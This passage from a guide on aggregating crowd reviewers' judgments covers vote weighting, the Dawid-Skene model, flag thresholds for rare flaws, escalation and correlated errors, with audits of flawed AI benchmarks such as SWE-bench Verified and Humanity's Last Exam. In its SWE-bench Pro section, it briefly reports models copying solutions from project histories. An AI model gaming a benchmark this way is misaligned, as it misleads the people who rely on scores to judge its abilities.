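The formula assumes that the organiser knows each reviewer's accuracy, but gold questions give only an estimate. The reviewer from the previous section who answered 18 of 20 gold questions correctly probably has an accuracy between 0.70 and 0.97, so her weight could be anywhere from 0.85 to 3.48. With a weight of 3.48 she would outvote four reviewers whose accuracy is 0.70, but with a weight of 0.85 she would only equal one of them.

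| Gold questions correct | 95% interval for accuracy | Range of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0.70 to 0.97 | 0.85 to 3.48 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 1.59 to 2.75 |
| 360 of 400 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 1.90 to 2.59 |

The problem is worst for reviewers with the highest observed accuracy, because the weight rises steeply as accuracy approaches 1. Raising accuracy from 0.60 to 0.69 adds about 0.39 to the weight, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.40. A reviewer with 20 correct answers out of 20 has an observed accuracy of 1 and therefore an infinite weight, so she could overrule any number of colleagues.

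The mean of the Beta distribution from the previous section gives a more sensible number. A reviewer with $c$ correct and $w$ wrong answers gets a weight of $\ln\frac{c+1}{w+1}$. The reviewer with 20 out of 20 has a weight of 3.04, and the one with 18 out of 20 has 1.85. A newcomer with three out of three has 1.39, slightly more than the 1.22 of a colleague with 16 out of 20. This is rather generous to the newcomer and follows from the uniform prior.

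An organiser who knows that reviewers are typically right about 70% of the time can instead start everyone with seven imaginary correct answers and three imaginary mistakes. The newcomer and the colleague with 16 out of 20 would then have nearly equal weights, about 1.2 each. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, use a similar idea in a voting method of their own. In one version, they treat each worker as having already labelled 15 items, with an error rate estimated from how much the crowd disagrees.

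Rough weights are often good enough, because a wrong weight does harm only if it changes which group of reviewers wins. With five reviewers, there are only seven different weighted majority rules, however the organiser sets the weights. Abramowitz and colleagues tested this by adding a chair to their panel of five. The chair sets the weights but is right only 60% of the time, and she estimates each reviewer's accuracy by how often that reviewer would agree with her. This makes every reviewer look closer to chance, and the best reviewer's weight falls from 2.2 to 0.32. But the other weights shrink too, so the best reviewer now loses only if all four others disagree. The panel is right 89.8% of the time, almost the same as with perfect weights.

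Even a mediocre chair can therefore improve a panel if she can tell good reviewers from bad ones. In simulations by Abramowitz and colleagues, adding more chairs rarely helped, and the extra people were often more useful as reviewers.

### Estimating accuracy from the votes themselves

Gold questions are expensive, and an organiser may have none. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for combining doctors' diagnoses that estimates the reviewers' error rates and the true verdicts together. The Dawid-Skene model describes each reviewer with a confusion matrix, a table of how likely she is to give each verdict when each verdict is true. For flaw-finding, the matrix contains her catch rate $c$ and her false-alarm rate $f$:

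| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| Item is flawed | $c$ | $1-c$ |
| Item is sound | $f$ | $1-f$ |

If the organiser knew which items were flawed, she could calculate these rates by counting. If she knew the rates, she could calculate how likely each item is to be flawed. She knows neither, so the method starts with a guess and alternates between the two calculations:

1. Set each item's starting probability of being flawed, $q_j$, to the share of reviewers who flagged it.
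2. Use these probabilities to estimate the overall flaw rate $\pi$ and each reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate. An item with $q_j = 2/3$ counts as two thirds of a flawed item and one third of a sound one.
3. Use the new rates to recalculate each item's probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers hardly change. Li and colleagues, for example, stop their own alternating method when no item's estimate moves by more than 0.1%.

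Write $x_{ij}=1$ if reviewer $i$ flags item $j$ and $x_{ij}=0$ if she passes it. Step 2 is then

$$\pi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j q_j, \qquad c_i = \frac{\sum_j q_j x_{ij}}{\sum_j q_j}, \qquad f_i = \frac{\sum_j (1-q_j)x_{ij}}{\sum_j (1-q_j)},$$

where $m$ is the number of items, and step 3 is Bayes' rule:

$$q_j = \frac{\pi\prod_i c_i^{x_{ij}}(1-c_i)^{1-x_{ij}}}{\pi\prod_i c_i^{x_{ij}}(1-c_i)^{1-x_{ij}} + (1-\pi)\prod_i f_i^{x_{ij}}(1-f_i)^{1-x_{ij}}}.$$

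Here is one round for three reviewers, Dina, Emil and Farah, who have each judged six items:

| Item | Dina | Emil | Farah | Starting probability | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flag | flag | flag | 100% | 95% |
| 2 | flag | flag | pass | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | flag | pass | flag | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | pass | pass | pass | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | pass | pass | flag | 33% | 17% |
| 6 | flag | pass | pass | 33% | 33% |

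The starting probabilities add up to 3, so the initial estimate is that three of the six items are flawed, and $\pi$ is set to 50%. Dina flagged items 1, 2, 3 and 6, whose probabilities of being flawed add up to 2.67, so her estimated catch rate is 2.67/3 = 89%. The probabilities that those four items are sound add up to 1.33, so her estimated false-alarm rate is 1.33/3 = 44%. By the same calculation, Emil has a catch rate of 56% and a false-alarm rate of 11%, and Farah has rates of 67% and 33%.

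Dina and Emil flagged item 2, and Farah passed it. The probability that the item is flawed and receives these votes is 0.5 × 0.889 × 0.556 × 0.333 = 0.082. The probability that it is sound and receives the same votes is 0.5 × 0.444 × 0.111 × 0.667 = 0.016. The new probability that item 2 is flawed is 0.082/(0.082 + 0.016), or about 83%.

Items 2 and 3 each have two flags, but item 2 is now more suspicious because Emil, who rarely flags anything, flagged it. Items 5 and 6 each have one flag, but item 5 looks safer. Dina passed item 5, and her pass counts for a lot because she would probably have flagged the item if it were flawed. Her flag on item 6 counts for less because she flags many sound items.

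This example also shows how the method can go wrong. With more rounds, Farah's catch rate and false-alarm rate both approach 50%, so her vote eventually has no effect. The estimates for items 3 and 6, on which Dina and Emil disagree, drift towards 50%. Six items are far too few to show that Farah is guessing, but the calculation treats each round's estimates as facts in the next round.

Larger, real datasets raise related difficulties. Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, point out that the alternating steps can settle on a poor answer if they start from a poor guess. An estimated accuracy that reaches exactly 0 or 1 also stays there, so Gao and Zhou keep every estimate slightly away from both. The votes fit equally well if every verdict and every reviewer's reliability are reversed, so choosing between the two versions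 requires assuming that reviewers are right more than half the time on average.

### Whether weighting helps in practice

Gao and Zhou constructed one case in which the Dawid-Skene model works much better than majority vote and another in which it works worse. In the case that favours the model, a few experts are always right and the other reviewers guess. If 10 of 100 reviewers are experts, the guesses usually cancel out, but on about 15% of items they outweigh the experts and the majority is wrong. The model can identify the experts because they keep agreeing with each other, and its error rate falls exponentially as the crowd grows. The proof of this assumes that every reviewer judges every item, and for 100 reviewers it requires roughly 120,000 items. The method may work with fewer, but the proof does not cover that.

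The case that favours majority vote has two types of item and two equal groups of reviewers. Each group is right 80% of the time on its own type and guesses on the other. If one type is rare, say 100 items out of 10,000, the model learns almost entirely from the common type. It gives most of the weight to the reviewers who are good at common items, so their guesses decide the rare ones. Gao and Zhou prove that, in a large enough dataset, there is at least a 30% chance that the number of errors is at least an eighth of the number of rare items. Majority vote with a large crowd does well on both types, because half the reviewers are always informed and the guesses of the other half tend to cancel out.

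Safety review can easily resemble this case. If a crowd grades mostly everyday chats and occasionally one about drug doses, a pharmacist who grades tone carelessly will have a low weight when a dangerous reply about doses comes up. Separate weights for each subject would help only if the organiser knew each item's subject.

Weighting votes by each voter's performance on questions with known answers has beaten simple majority vote on several language tasks, according to the survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022). Li and colleagues compared majority vote with nine older models that don't use known answers on 19 real datasets, 16 of which averaged at least five votes per item. Majority vote was right on 82.0% of items on average, the Dawid-Skene model on 83.1% and the best of the nine on 83.5%.

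According to the abstract of that study, most models did worse than majority vote, but in its results seven of the nine had a higher average accuracy. Their advantage was small and varied between datasets. Only GLAD, which also estimates how hard each item is, had a statistically significant lead at the 5% level. It took more than three hours, compared with 3.5 seconds for majority vote. Li and colleagues' method also reached 83.5% and had a more consistent advantage.

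Models with a full confusion matrix did well on datasets where workers behaved very differently depending on the true answer. They did less well where there were too few votes to estimate every worker's matrix, or too few items with a particular true answer to estimate how workers voted on them. Rare flaws cause the second problem. If 1% of items are flawed, a reviewer who judges 400 items sees about four flawed ones, far too few to estimate her catch rate.

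A larger test gives weighting more support. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) published about six million votes from a platform run by the Chinese games company NetEase in *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms*. About 2,400 workers had answered almost a million multiple-choice questions, such as which of several pictured gestures differed most from the others, with about six votes per question. Some of the results below come from applying each method separately to each batch of similar questions. Workers usually completed a batch within a day.

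| Method | All questions together | Each batch separately |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| ZenCrowd, with one accuracy per worker | 95.3% | 96.7% |

ZenCrowd removed about a third of the majority's errors when applied to all the questions at once. Running it batch by batch raised accuracy further, probably because workers' accuracy varied between tasks and over time. Two models more complicated than ZenCrowd were less accurate than majority vote on the full set, at 91.1% and 88.0%. These results may overstate the benefit of weighting, because NetEase used similar algorithms, along with expert supervisors, to establish the reference answers.

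Herde and colleagues instead measured the accuracy of AI models trained on crowd labels. They compared 13 training methods on 35 versions of their five datasets. Training on majority-vote labels ranked worst overall, no matter how the researchers tuned the methods. Some versions contained only the workers' worst labels, where knowing whom to trust is especially useful, so the result may apply less strongly to a well-screened crowd.

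Weights can also come from a test of general ability. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020) tested US crowd workers with three questions based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to reconsider an intuitive but wrong answer. The workers then judged the truth of 180 public statements, with ten workers judging each one. A three-question test takes little time and needs no gold questions, but it has only four possible scores. Suppose people who pass are right 75% of the time and the others 65%. Their weights are then 1.10 and 0.62, so one person who passed cannot outvote two who failed, and the weights never change the verdict of a panel of three. In a panel of five, two who passed could outvote three who failed.

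Weighting seems most worthwhile when reviewers differ widely in accuracy and each has a long record on similar items. An organiser with a well-screened crowd and five or more votes per item can expect weighting to raise the accuracy of verdicts by perhaps one to three percentage points, and a simple model will provide most of that gain.

### How many flags should count when flaws are rare

When flaws are rare, a rule can be very accurate without catching any of them, so an organiser has to compare rules by their catch rates and false-alarm rates.

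Suppose each reviewer independently catches 60% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound items. If any flag counts, three reviewers miss a flaw only when all of them miss it, which happens with probability 0.4³ = 6.4%. They therefore catch 93.6% of flaws. They also flag a sound item unless all three pass it, which means a false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. With 10,000 items, of which 100 are flawed, several rules compare as follows:

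| Rule | Flaws caught | Sound items flagged | Items flagged, out of 10,000 | Share of flagged items truly flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60.0% | 10.0% | 1,050 | 6% |
| Any of three | 93.6% | 27.1% | 2,777 | 3% |
| Majority of three | 64.8% | 2.8% | 342 | 19% |
| All three | 21.6% | 0.1% | 32 | 69% |
| Two of five | 91.3% | 8.1% | 898 | 10% |

A majority vote among three reviewers catches hardly more flaws than a single reviewer. The two extra reviewers mainly reduce false alarms, which is useful if a flag automatically deletes an item but does little to help find dangerous replies before launch. Counting any flag catches nearly 29 more flaws than a majority vote, but someone has to examine about 2,430 more items, or roughly 85 for each extra flaw.

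The two-of-five rule catches almost as many flaws as "any of three" and leaves about 1,880 fewer items to examine. But it requires 20,000 extra reviews, so it saves money only if examining a flagged item costs more than about ten times as much as an ordinary review. Adding reviewers soon becomes impractical if one flag is still enough to send an item for examination. Ten reviewers would catch almost every flaw but would also flag 65% of the sound items.

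Choosing the most probable verdict for each item can still miss most flaws when flaws are rare. Liu and Wang (2019), in *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing*, write the Dawid-Skene verdict as a weighted vote that also includes how common each answer is overall. If 1% of items are flawed, the starting odds are 99 to 1 that an item is sound. Even after two of the three reviewers flag it, the probability that it is flawed is only about 14%, so the most probable verdict is "sound". Only a unanimous panel can overcome the starting odds, so the rule would miss 78% of the flaws.

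### When a dispute should go to an expert

Most organisers cannot treat every flag as a final verdict, so they have to decide which items deserve a closer look from someone with more skill or time. The decision depends on how likely the item is to be flawed and how much a missed flaw would cost. If an expert reliably recognises flaws, sending her an item is worthwhile when

$$q \times \text{cost of a missed flaw} > \text{cost of an expert check},$$

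where $q$ is the probability that the item is flawed after the reviewers have voted. With the same three reviewers and a flaw rate of 1%, the 10,000 items divide up like this:

| Flags | Items | Flawed items among them | Probability of a flaw | Expert checks per flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,224 | 6.4 | 0.09% | 1,129 |
| 1 | 2,435 | 28.8 | 1.2% | 85 |
| 2 | 311 | 43.2 | 13.9% | 7 |
| 3 | 32 | 21.6 | 68.6% | 1.5 |

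If catching a flaw is worth 20 expert checks, the organiser should send the expert every output with at least two flags. If it is worth 500, one flag is enough. The one-flag rule suits flaws as serious as a reply that tells a suicidal user how to kill himself. Catching a slightly stiff tone is not worth even 20 checks.

Escalating items whenever reviewers disagree, as many organisers would, treats two flags and one pass the same as one flag and two passes, even though the item is about twelve times as likely to be flawed in the first case. The rule also skips items that all three reviewers flagged, nearly a third of which are sound in this example. If a flag deletes an item or costs a contractor money, these unanimous flags deserve a check too.

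Liu and Wang use a more refined version of escalation to save money on labelling. They train software to imitate each worker, then calculate a confidence margin, the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. If the margin is large, they accept the software's answer, and otherwise they ask human workers. On several datasets, this came close to the accuracy of having every worker label everything, with as little as 0.1 human labels per item. This margin would be misleading for rare and serious flaws. An item with two flags has an 86% chance of being sound and a 14% chance of being flawed, so the wide margin would favour passing it even though an expert ought to see it.

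An expert's vote also has to be more informative than another ordinary vote. When two of the three reviewers have flagged an item, the probability of a flaw is 14%. A fourth reviewer of the same quality would raise it to 49% by flagging the item or lower it to 7% by passing it, so the verdict would remain uncertain either way. An expert with a catch rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2% would raise it to 88% with a flag or lower it to less than 1% with a pass. An expert usually needs relevant knowledge or time to check the facts to be that accurate. A project manager who only has the authority to overrule the reviewers may be no more accurate than they are.

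Organisers can pay for some of this expertise by requesting a third review only when the first two disagree. Under majority vote, the third reviewer cannot change the verdict otherwise. In the example, the first two reviewers disagree on about 18% of items, so this reduces the number of reviews from 30,000 to about 21,830 without changing any verdicts. The method does not work if a single flag decides the verdict, because the third reviewer might be the only one to notice a flaw.

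The organiser can also use the expert's findings to update the reviewers' reputations, but escalation makes those findings a biased sample. If she sees only items with at least two flags, she never learns about flaws that only one reviewer or none noticed. Each reviewer will have flagged about 78% of the flaws she confirms, although the true catch rate is 60%. To correct this, the organiser also has to send her a random sample of the other items, including some that everyone passed. Finding a flaw among the items everyone passed takes 1,129 checks on average, so a small sample of them will usually contain none. If it contains several, the reviewers are probably missing far more flaws than their scores suggest.

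## Errors that all the reviewers share

An extra vote corrects a mistake only if the extra reviewer is unlikely to make the same one. Three reviewers who follow the same guide, lack the same piece of knowledge and spend the same five minutes on an item may all miss the same error. Even an organiser who acts on a single flag will then pass the item, and reputation weights make no difference because all the votes agree.

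### How many independent reviewers a panel is worth

Suppose $n$ reviewers each score an item, and each score differs from the item's true quality by an error with variance $\sigma^2$. The correlation $r$ between two reviewers' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two always make the same error. If every pair of reviewers has the same correlation, the variance of the average score is

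$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left(n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+(n-1)r\right).$$

The average of $m$ independent scores has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two variances equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of reviewers:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.4 are therefore worth 5/2.6, or about 1.9 independent reviewers. Larger panels gain very little:

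| Reviewers | $r$ = 0.1 | $r$ = 0.2 | $r$ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

If reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.4, an organiser who pays for 100 reviewers instead of five gains the equivalent of about half an independent reviewer.

The formula is exact for average scores but only a rough guide for votes. It fits the film reviews in the benchmark by Herde and colleagues fairly well. Majority voting over five or six labels reduced the error rate there from 20.9% to 11.0%. Three independent reviewers would have reduced it to 11.3%, so the five or six reviewers were about as accurate together as three independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2.

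Errors are correlated whenever some flaws are harder to notice than others. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of flaws overall, but this is an average of 90% for the easy half and 30% for the hard half. Two reviewers then both miss 25% of the flaws, compared with 16% if all flaws were equally hard. This works out to a correlation of 0.375, so five such reviewers are worth two. The share of flaws caught under each rule is as follows:

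| Rule | All flaws equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Majority of five | 68.3% | 57.7% |
| Any flag from five | 99.0% | 91.6% |

A majority vote now catches fewer flaws than one reviewer working alone. As the panel grows, the vote catches nearly all the easy flaws and almost none of the hard ones, so its catch rate approaches 50%. Acting on a flag from any one reviewer works better, but the five reviewers still miss about eight times as many flaws as they would if their errors were independent.

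An organiser cannot measure this correlation from the votes alone, because two reviewers who agree may both be right. The Dawid-Skene model assumes that mistakes are independent, so it treats agreement on a shared mistake as evidence that the reviewers are accurate and may give them more weight. Gold questions can reveal shared errors, but only about flaws that somebody has already found.

### The review behind SWE-bench Verified

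SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, tests whether AI models can fix real software bugs. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the project's code and a user's description of the problem, and writes a change to the code. One set of automated tests then checks that the bug is gone, and another checks that everything else still works. The model never sees the tests. The programmers who fixed the original bug wrote the tests for it to check their own solution rather than every possible one.

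OpenAI noticed that correct solutions could fail these tests and organised a large human review, described in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Its engineers first labelled 50 tasks by hand as an entry test, much like a set of gold questions. The 93 Python developers who took part had to pass it. Three developers then separately reviewed each of 1,699 randomly selected tasks. They rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 counted as severe.

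OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings, so a single severe flag removed a task, as under the any-flag rule. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for their descriptions and 61.1% for their tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and acknowledged that some of those were probably sound. It chose 500 of the roughly 540 that remained and named the set SWE-bench Verified. The best score of its GPT-4o model was 33.2% on the new set and 16% on the original. Companies soon began quoting SWE-bench Verified scores when they launched new models.

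Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the set a year later. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, and judged 14 invalid. They applied this rate to the other unsolved tasks and, for the upper estimate, also to tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved. They were confident in the remaining tasks partly because three independent people had checked each one.

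In February 2026, OpenAI published a second review and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found that 59.4% of the tasks were flawed:

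| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the description never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

These 82 tasks are about 16% of the 500 that passed the first review. This is well above Brand and Denain's upper estimate, even though they deliberately judged tasks strictly. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still cites the estimate of 5% to 10%.

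The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, and a model is more likely to fail a task whose tests reject correct solutions. The audit left out the other 362 tasks, so 16% is a minimum for the whole benchmark if the engineers' verdicts were right. OpenAI also had some interest in the outcome, since its models were losing marks on these tasks.

### Why three developers missed the same flaw

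The numbers do not prove that the developers shared their errors, because three mediocre reviewers with independent errors could have missed as many flaws. If flaws were as common among all 540 surviving tasks as in the final 500, the first review missed about 88 flawed tasks. If all of the roughly 1,160 tasks it removed were flawed, the developers missed 88 of 1,248, or 7%. Three independent reviewers who each catch 59% of flaws would together miss the same share. If only half of the removed tasks were flawed, the matching catch rate would be about 49% per reviewer.

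The flaws themselves are better evidence of a shared cause. One of the tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user had complained that pylint's program diagrams ignored type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this added a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the user's description doesn't mention. If a model fixes the diagrams with a function of any other name, the tests stop with an error before they check any diagrams.

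The developers had been looking for this kind of flaw. OpenAI's 2024 announcement illustrated it with a task whose test required the exact wording of a warning that the description did not mention. The pylint task therefore more likely survived because its tests look reasonable next to the original fix, which passes them, than because the guide had left something out. To see the flaw, a reviewer has to think of a different correct fix and check whether it would pass too. If all three reviewers skip that step, a fourth who works the same way will probably skip it too.

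A task from sympy, a mathematics library, is flawed in a slightly different way. The original programmer fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed the bug in the description but failed the tests for the other two. A reviewer could have noticed this by comparing the tests with the description line by line, but she would have had to work out which lines tested which bug. OpenAI gave the developers time to get to know each project but did not require prior expertise in it.

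OpenAI used o3's repeated failures to decide which tasks to reread. When a strong model keeps failing a task, the problem may be hard or the test may be bad, and the only way to tell is to examine what the test requires. The developers who judged the tasks in 2024 did so before a model as strong as o3 could produce such failures.

The audit also found that models had been trained on some of the tasks and their solutions. This fault, known as contamination, is separate from a bad test. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, each model could reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes. A reviewer cannot detect contamination by reading a task.

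Contamination can also hide flawed tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. A model that knows the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct fixes, so an auditor who looks only at tasks that models fail will miss some flawed tests.

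### Questions selected because models got them wrong

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions across more than 100 subjects. Nearly 1,000 academics and other experts wrote them for the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the organisers first put each question to several leading models and generally kept it only if the models failed. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions remained. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question between one and three reviews and helped its author improve it. In a second round, organisers and trained reviewers approved the best questions.

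Keeping only the questions that models fail makes a question set harder, but it also raises the proportion with errors. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and models fail 15% of the 950 sound ones. Models will fail nearly all of the 50 bad questions, because a correct answer does not match the key. Human reviewers then receive about 142 sound questions and 50 bad ones, so the error rate has risen from 5% to about 26% before review begins.

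The reviewers were in a poor position to remove these errors. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check fully that the answer was accurate. Another reviewer working under the same rule would skip the same check, and so miss the same errors. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, later used human reviewers and AI to compare the biology and chemistry answers with published research, and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading.

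In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole set. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the official one. In-house experts then made the final decision. For questions that seemed repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose one correction or combined the two.

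| Outcome | Questions | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as released | 668 | 27% |
| Repaired | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 73% figure overstates the share of wrong answers, because it includes uncertain questions, many of which may be sound, and some repaired questions where only the explanation was faulty, which does not affect a model's score. The share of questions with errors that do affect scores can be roughly estimated from the published results. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 percentage points on questions with a corrected problem or answer, and 9.95 points on the full text-only set. If the whole gain came from the corrected questions, they make up 9.95/38.04, or about 26%, of the full text-only set. The same calculation for the six other models with published figures gives between 24% and 29%, close to what FutureHouse found in biology and chemistry.

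Part of the gain may be circular. The models' answers helped the experts decide which questions to correct, so a correction was more likely to move an official answer towards a model's answer than away from it. Some corrections are debatable. One question is about a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. The task is to say how many words would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was slightly fewer than all of them, because hardware can round numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to all of them, which is right in theory, but the rounding difference can happen on a real computer.

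### Errors in problems by research mathematicians

Errors can also survive when the authors and reviewers are leading experts. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes them as "crafted and vetted by expert mathematicians". A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. A mathematician who vets such a problem without solving it from scratch has to rely partly on the author's solution, so she may well accept a mistake in it.

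In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. Human reviewers then went through the set. A month later, Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% of the set in total. Errors were no more common in the hardest problems than in the rest. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in the top tier (38%) and 43% of the others.

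Mathematicians at a workshop in Leipzig, Germany, had somewhat better safeguards against errors. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes et al., 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions. Each contributor had to write out a full solution after submitting an answer, and several found mistakes in their own work while doing so. All the contributors could also see every question along with the models' answers and solutions, and their discussions led to more corrections.

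An AI review after the workshop still flagged 16 possible problems. The authors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and removed three. When stronger models attempted the questions, the authors corrected four more answers. Three of the corrected answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's, but the fourth matched neither the model's answer nor the original. A strong model's disagreement was therefore a good reason to recheck a question, but did not establish the correct answer.

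Adding a different kind of check can catch more flaws than adding another similar reviewer, even if the check is less accurate overall. In the earlier example with easy and hard flaws, five reviewers miss 8.4% of flaws when any flag counts. Adding a sixth similar reviewer reduces this to 5.9%. Adding a checker that catches only 50% of flaws instead reduces it to 4.2%, if it catches the flaws that are hard for the reviewers as often as the easy ones. An AI model can be such a checker if it tends to miss different flaws than the reviewers do. But running the same model many times does not provide many independent checks, because the runs are likely to share most of their errors.

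### How engineers and AI investigators differed on SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. SWE-bench Pro also used a program to collect tasks from the histories of software projects, so it could easily have had the same kinds of bad test. On the 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of these tasks and withdrew its recommendation.

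OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a two-stage audit. An automated filter first examined each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI investigators and human engineers then separately reviewed those 286.

The investigators were AI agents that could read the project's files, run the tests and study how models had failed. This helped them tell whether nearby code showed what a vague instruction meant. OpenAI ran them several times on each task, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgment. Five trained engineers also reviewed each task. They first formed their own opinion from the description, the tests and the original solution, and could then read the automated analysis. If they disagreed or were unsure, the task went to further review.

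| | AI investigators with a researcher | Human engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Tests too weak as the main flaw, share of all tasks | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The engineers judged more tasks to be broken than the AI investigators did, and more often gave a task several labels. When the AI investigators assigned a task to a category of flaw, the engineers' judgments overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. The two groups differed most on weak tests, which check so little that an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main flaw in about 69 tasks, and the AI investigators in about 30.

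OpenAI attributes the difference to caution by the AI investigators and the researcher who supervised them. This is plausible, but the engineers may also have been too severe. An agent that has searched the project may correctly decide that a competent programmer could work out a missing detail, while an engineer who relies mainly on the description, the tests and the original solution might call the same task unfair. Without a reference answer, the audit cannot show which group was more accurate. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%, which lies between the two results.

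The engineers' verdicts were also not a fully independent check on the software. The engineers could read its analysis before giving their final labels, and they reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, not the other 445. If the filter relied heavily on failed attempts, it would be especially likely to miss weak tests, because an incomplete solution that passes leaves no failure to investigate.

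The audit also looked for faults in the tasks rather than for cheating. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Even a task with a clear description and excellent tests can be useless for measuring a model that can look up the answer.

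## Reviewer bias, working conditions and honest disagreement

When two reviewers disagree about an answer, one may have been careless, the answer's style may have swayed one of them, or they may want different things from it. These cases need different remedies but look identical in a table of votes.

In an opinion article for the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a public-service chatbot that explains who can join a government scheme but omits the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because all its information about eligibility is true. A second fails it because a citizen who relied on it could apply too late. Both have read the answer carefully, but they disagree about whether an answer has to be useful as well as true.

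Suppose two more reviewers pass the same answer. One is careless and stops reading after the first paragraph. The other reads the whole answer and would agree that it should give the deadline, but he assumes it is complete because it is long, orderly and confidently worded. His mistake is a bias, because other polished answers will probably mislead him in the same way. The vote is now three to one in the answer's favour, and the count doesn't show that each pass had a different cause.

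Tallam would treat each of these cases differently. If a reviewer missed something that the guide requires, the organiser should correct the verdict. If the guide never mentioned deadlines, the organiser should change it and recheck earlier batches. If the reviewers disagree about priorities, such as whether a customer-service bot should offer a refund at once or try to fix the problem first, the institution should decide instead of leaving it to a majority of contractors.

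### Time limits, vague instructions and pay per task

Reviewers may look careless because they have too little time to be careful. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* presents a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15. More than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Median pay was $15 an hour. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time.

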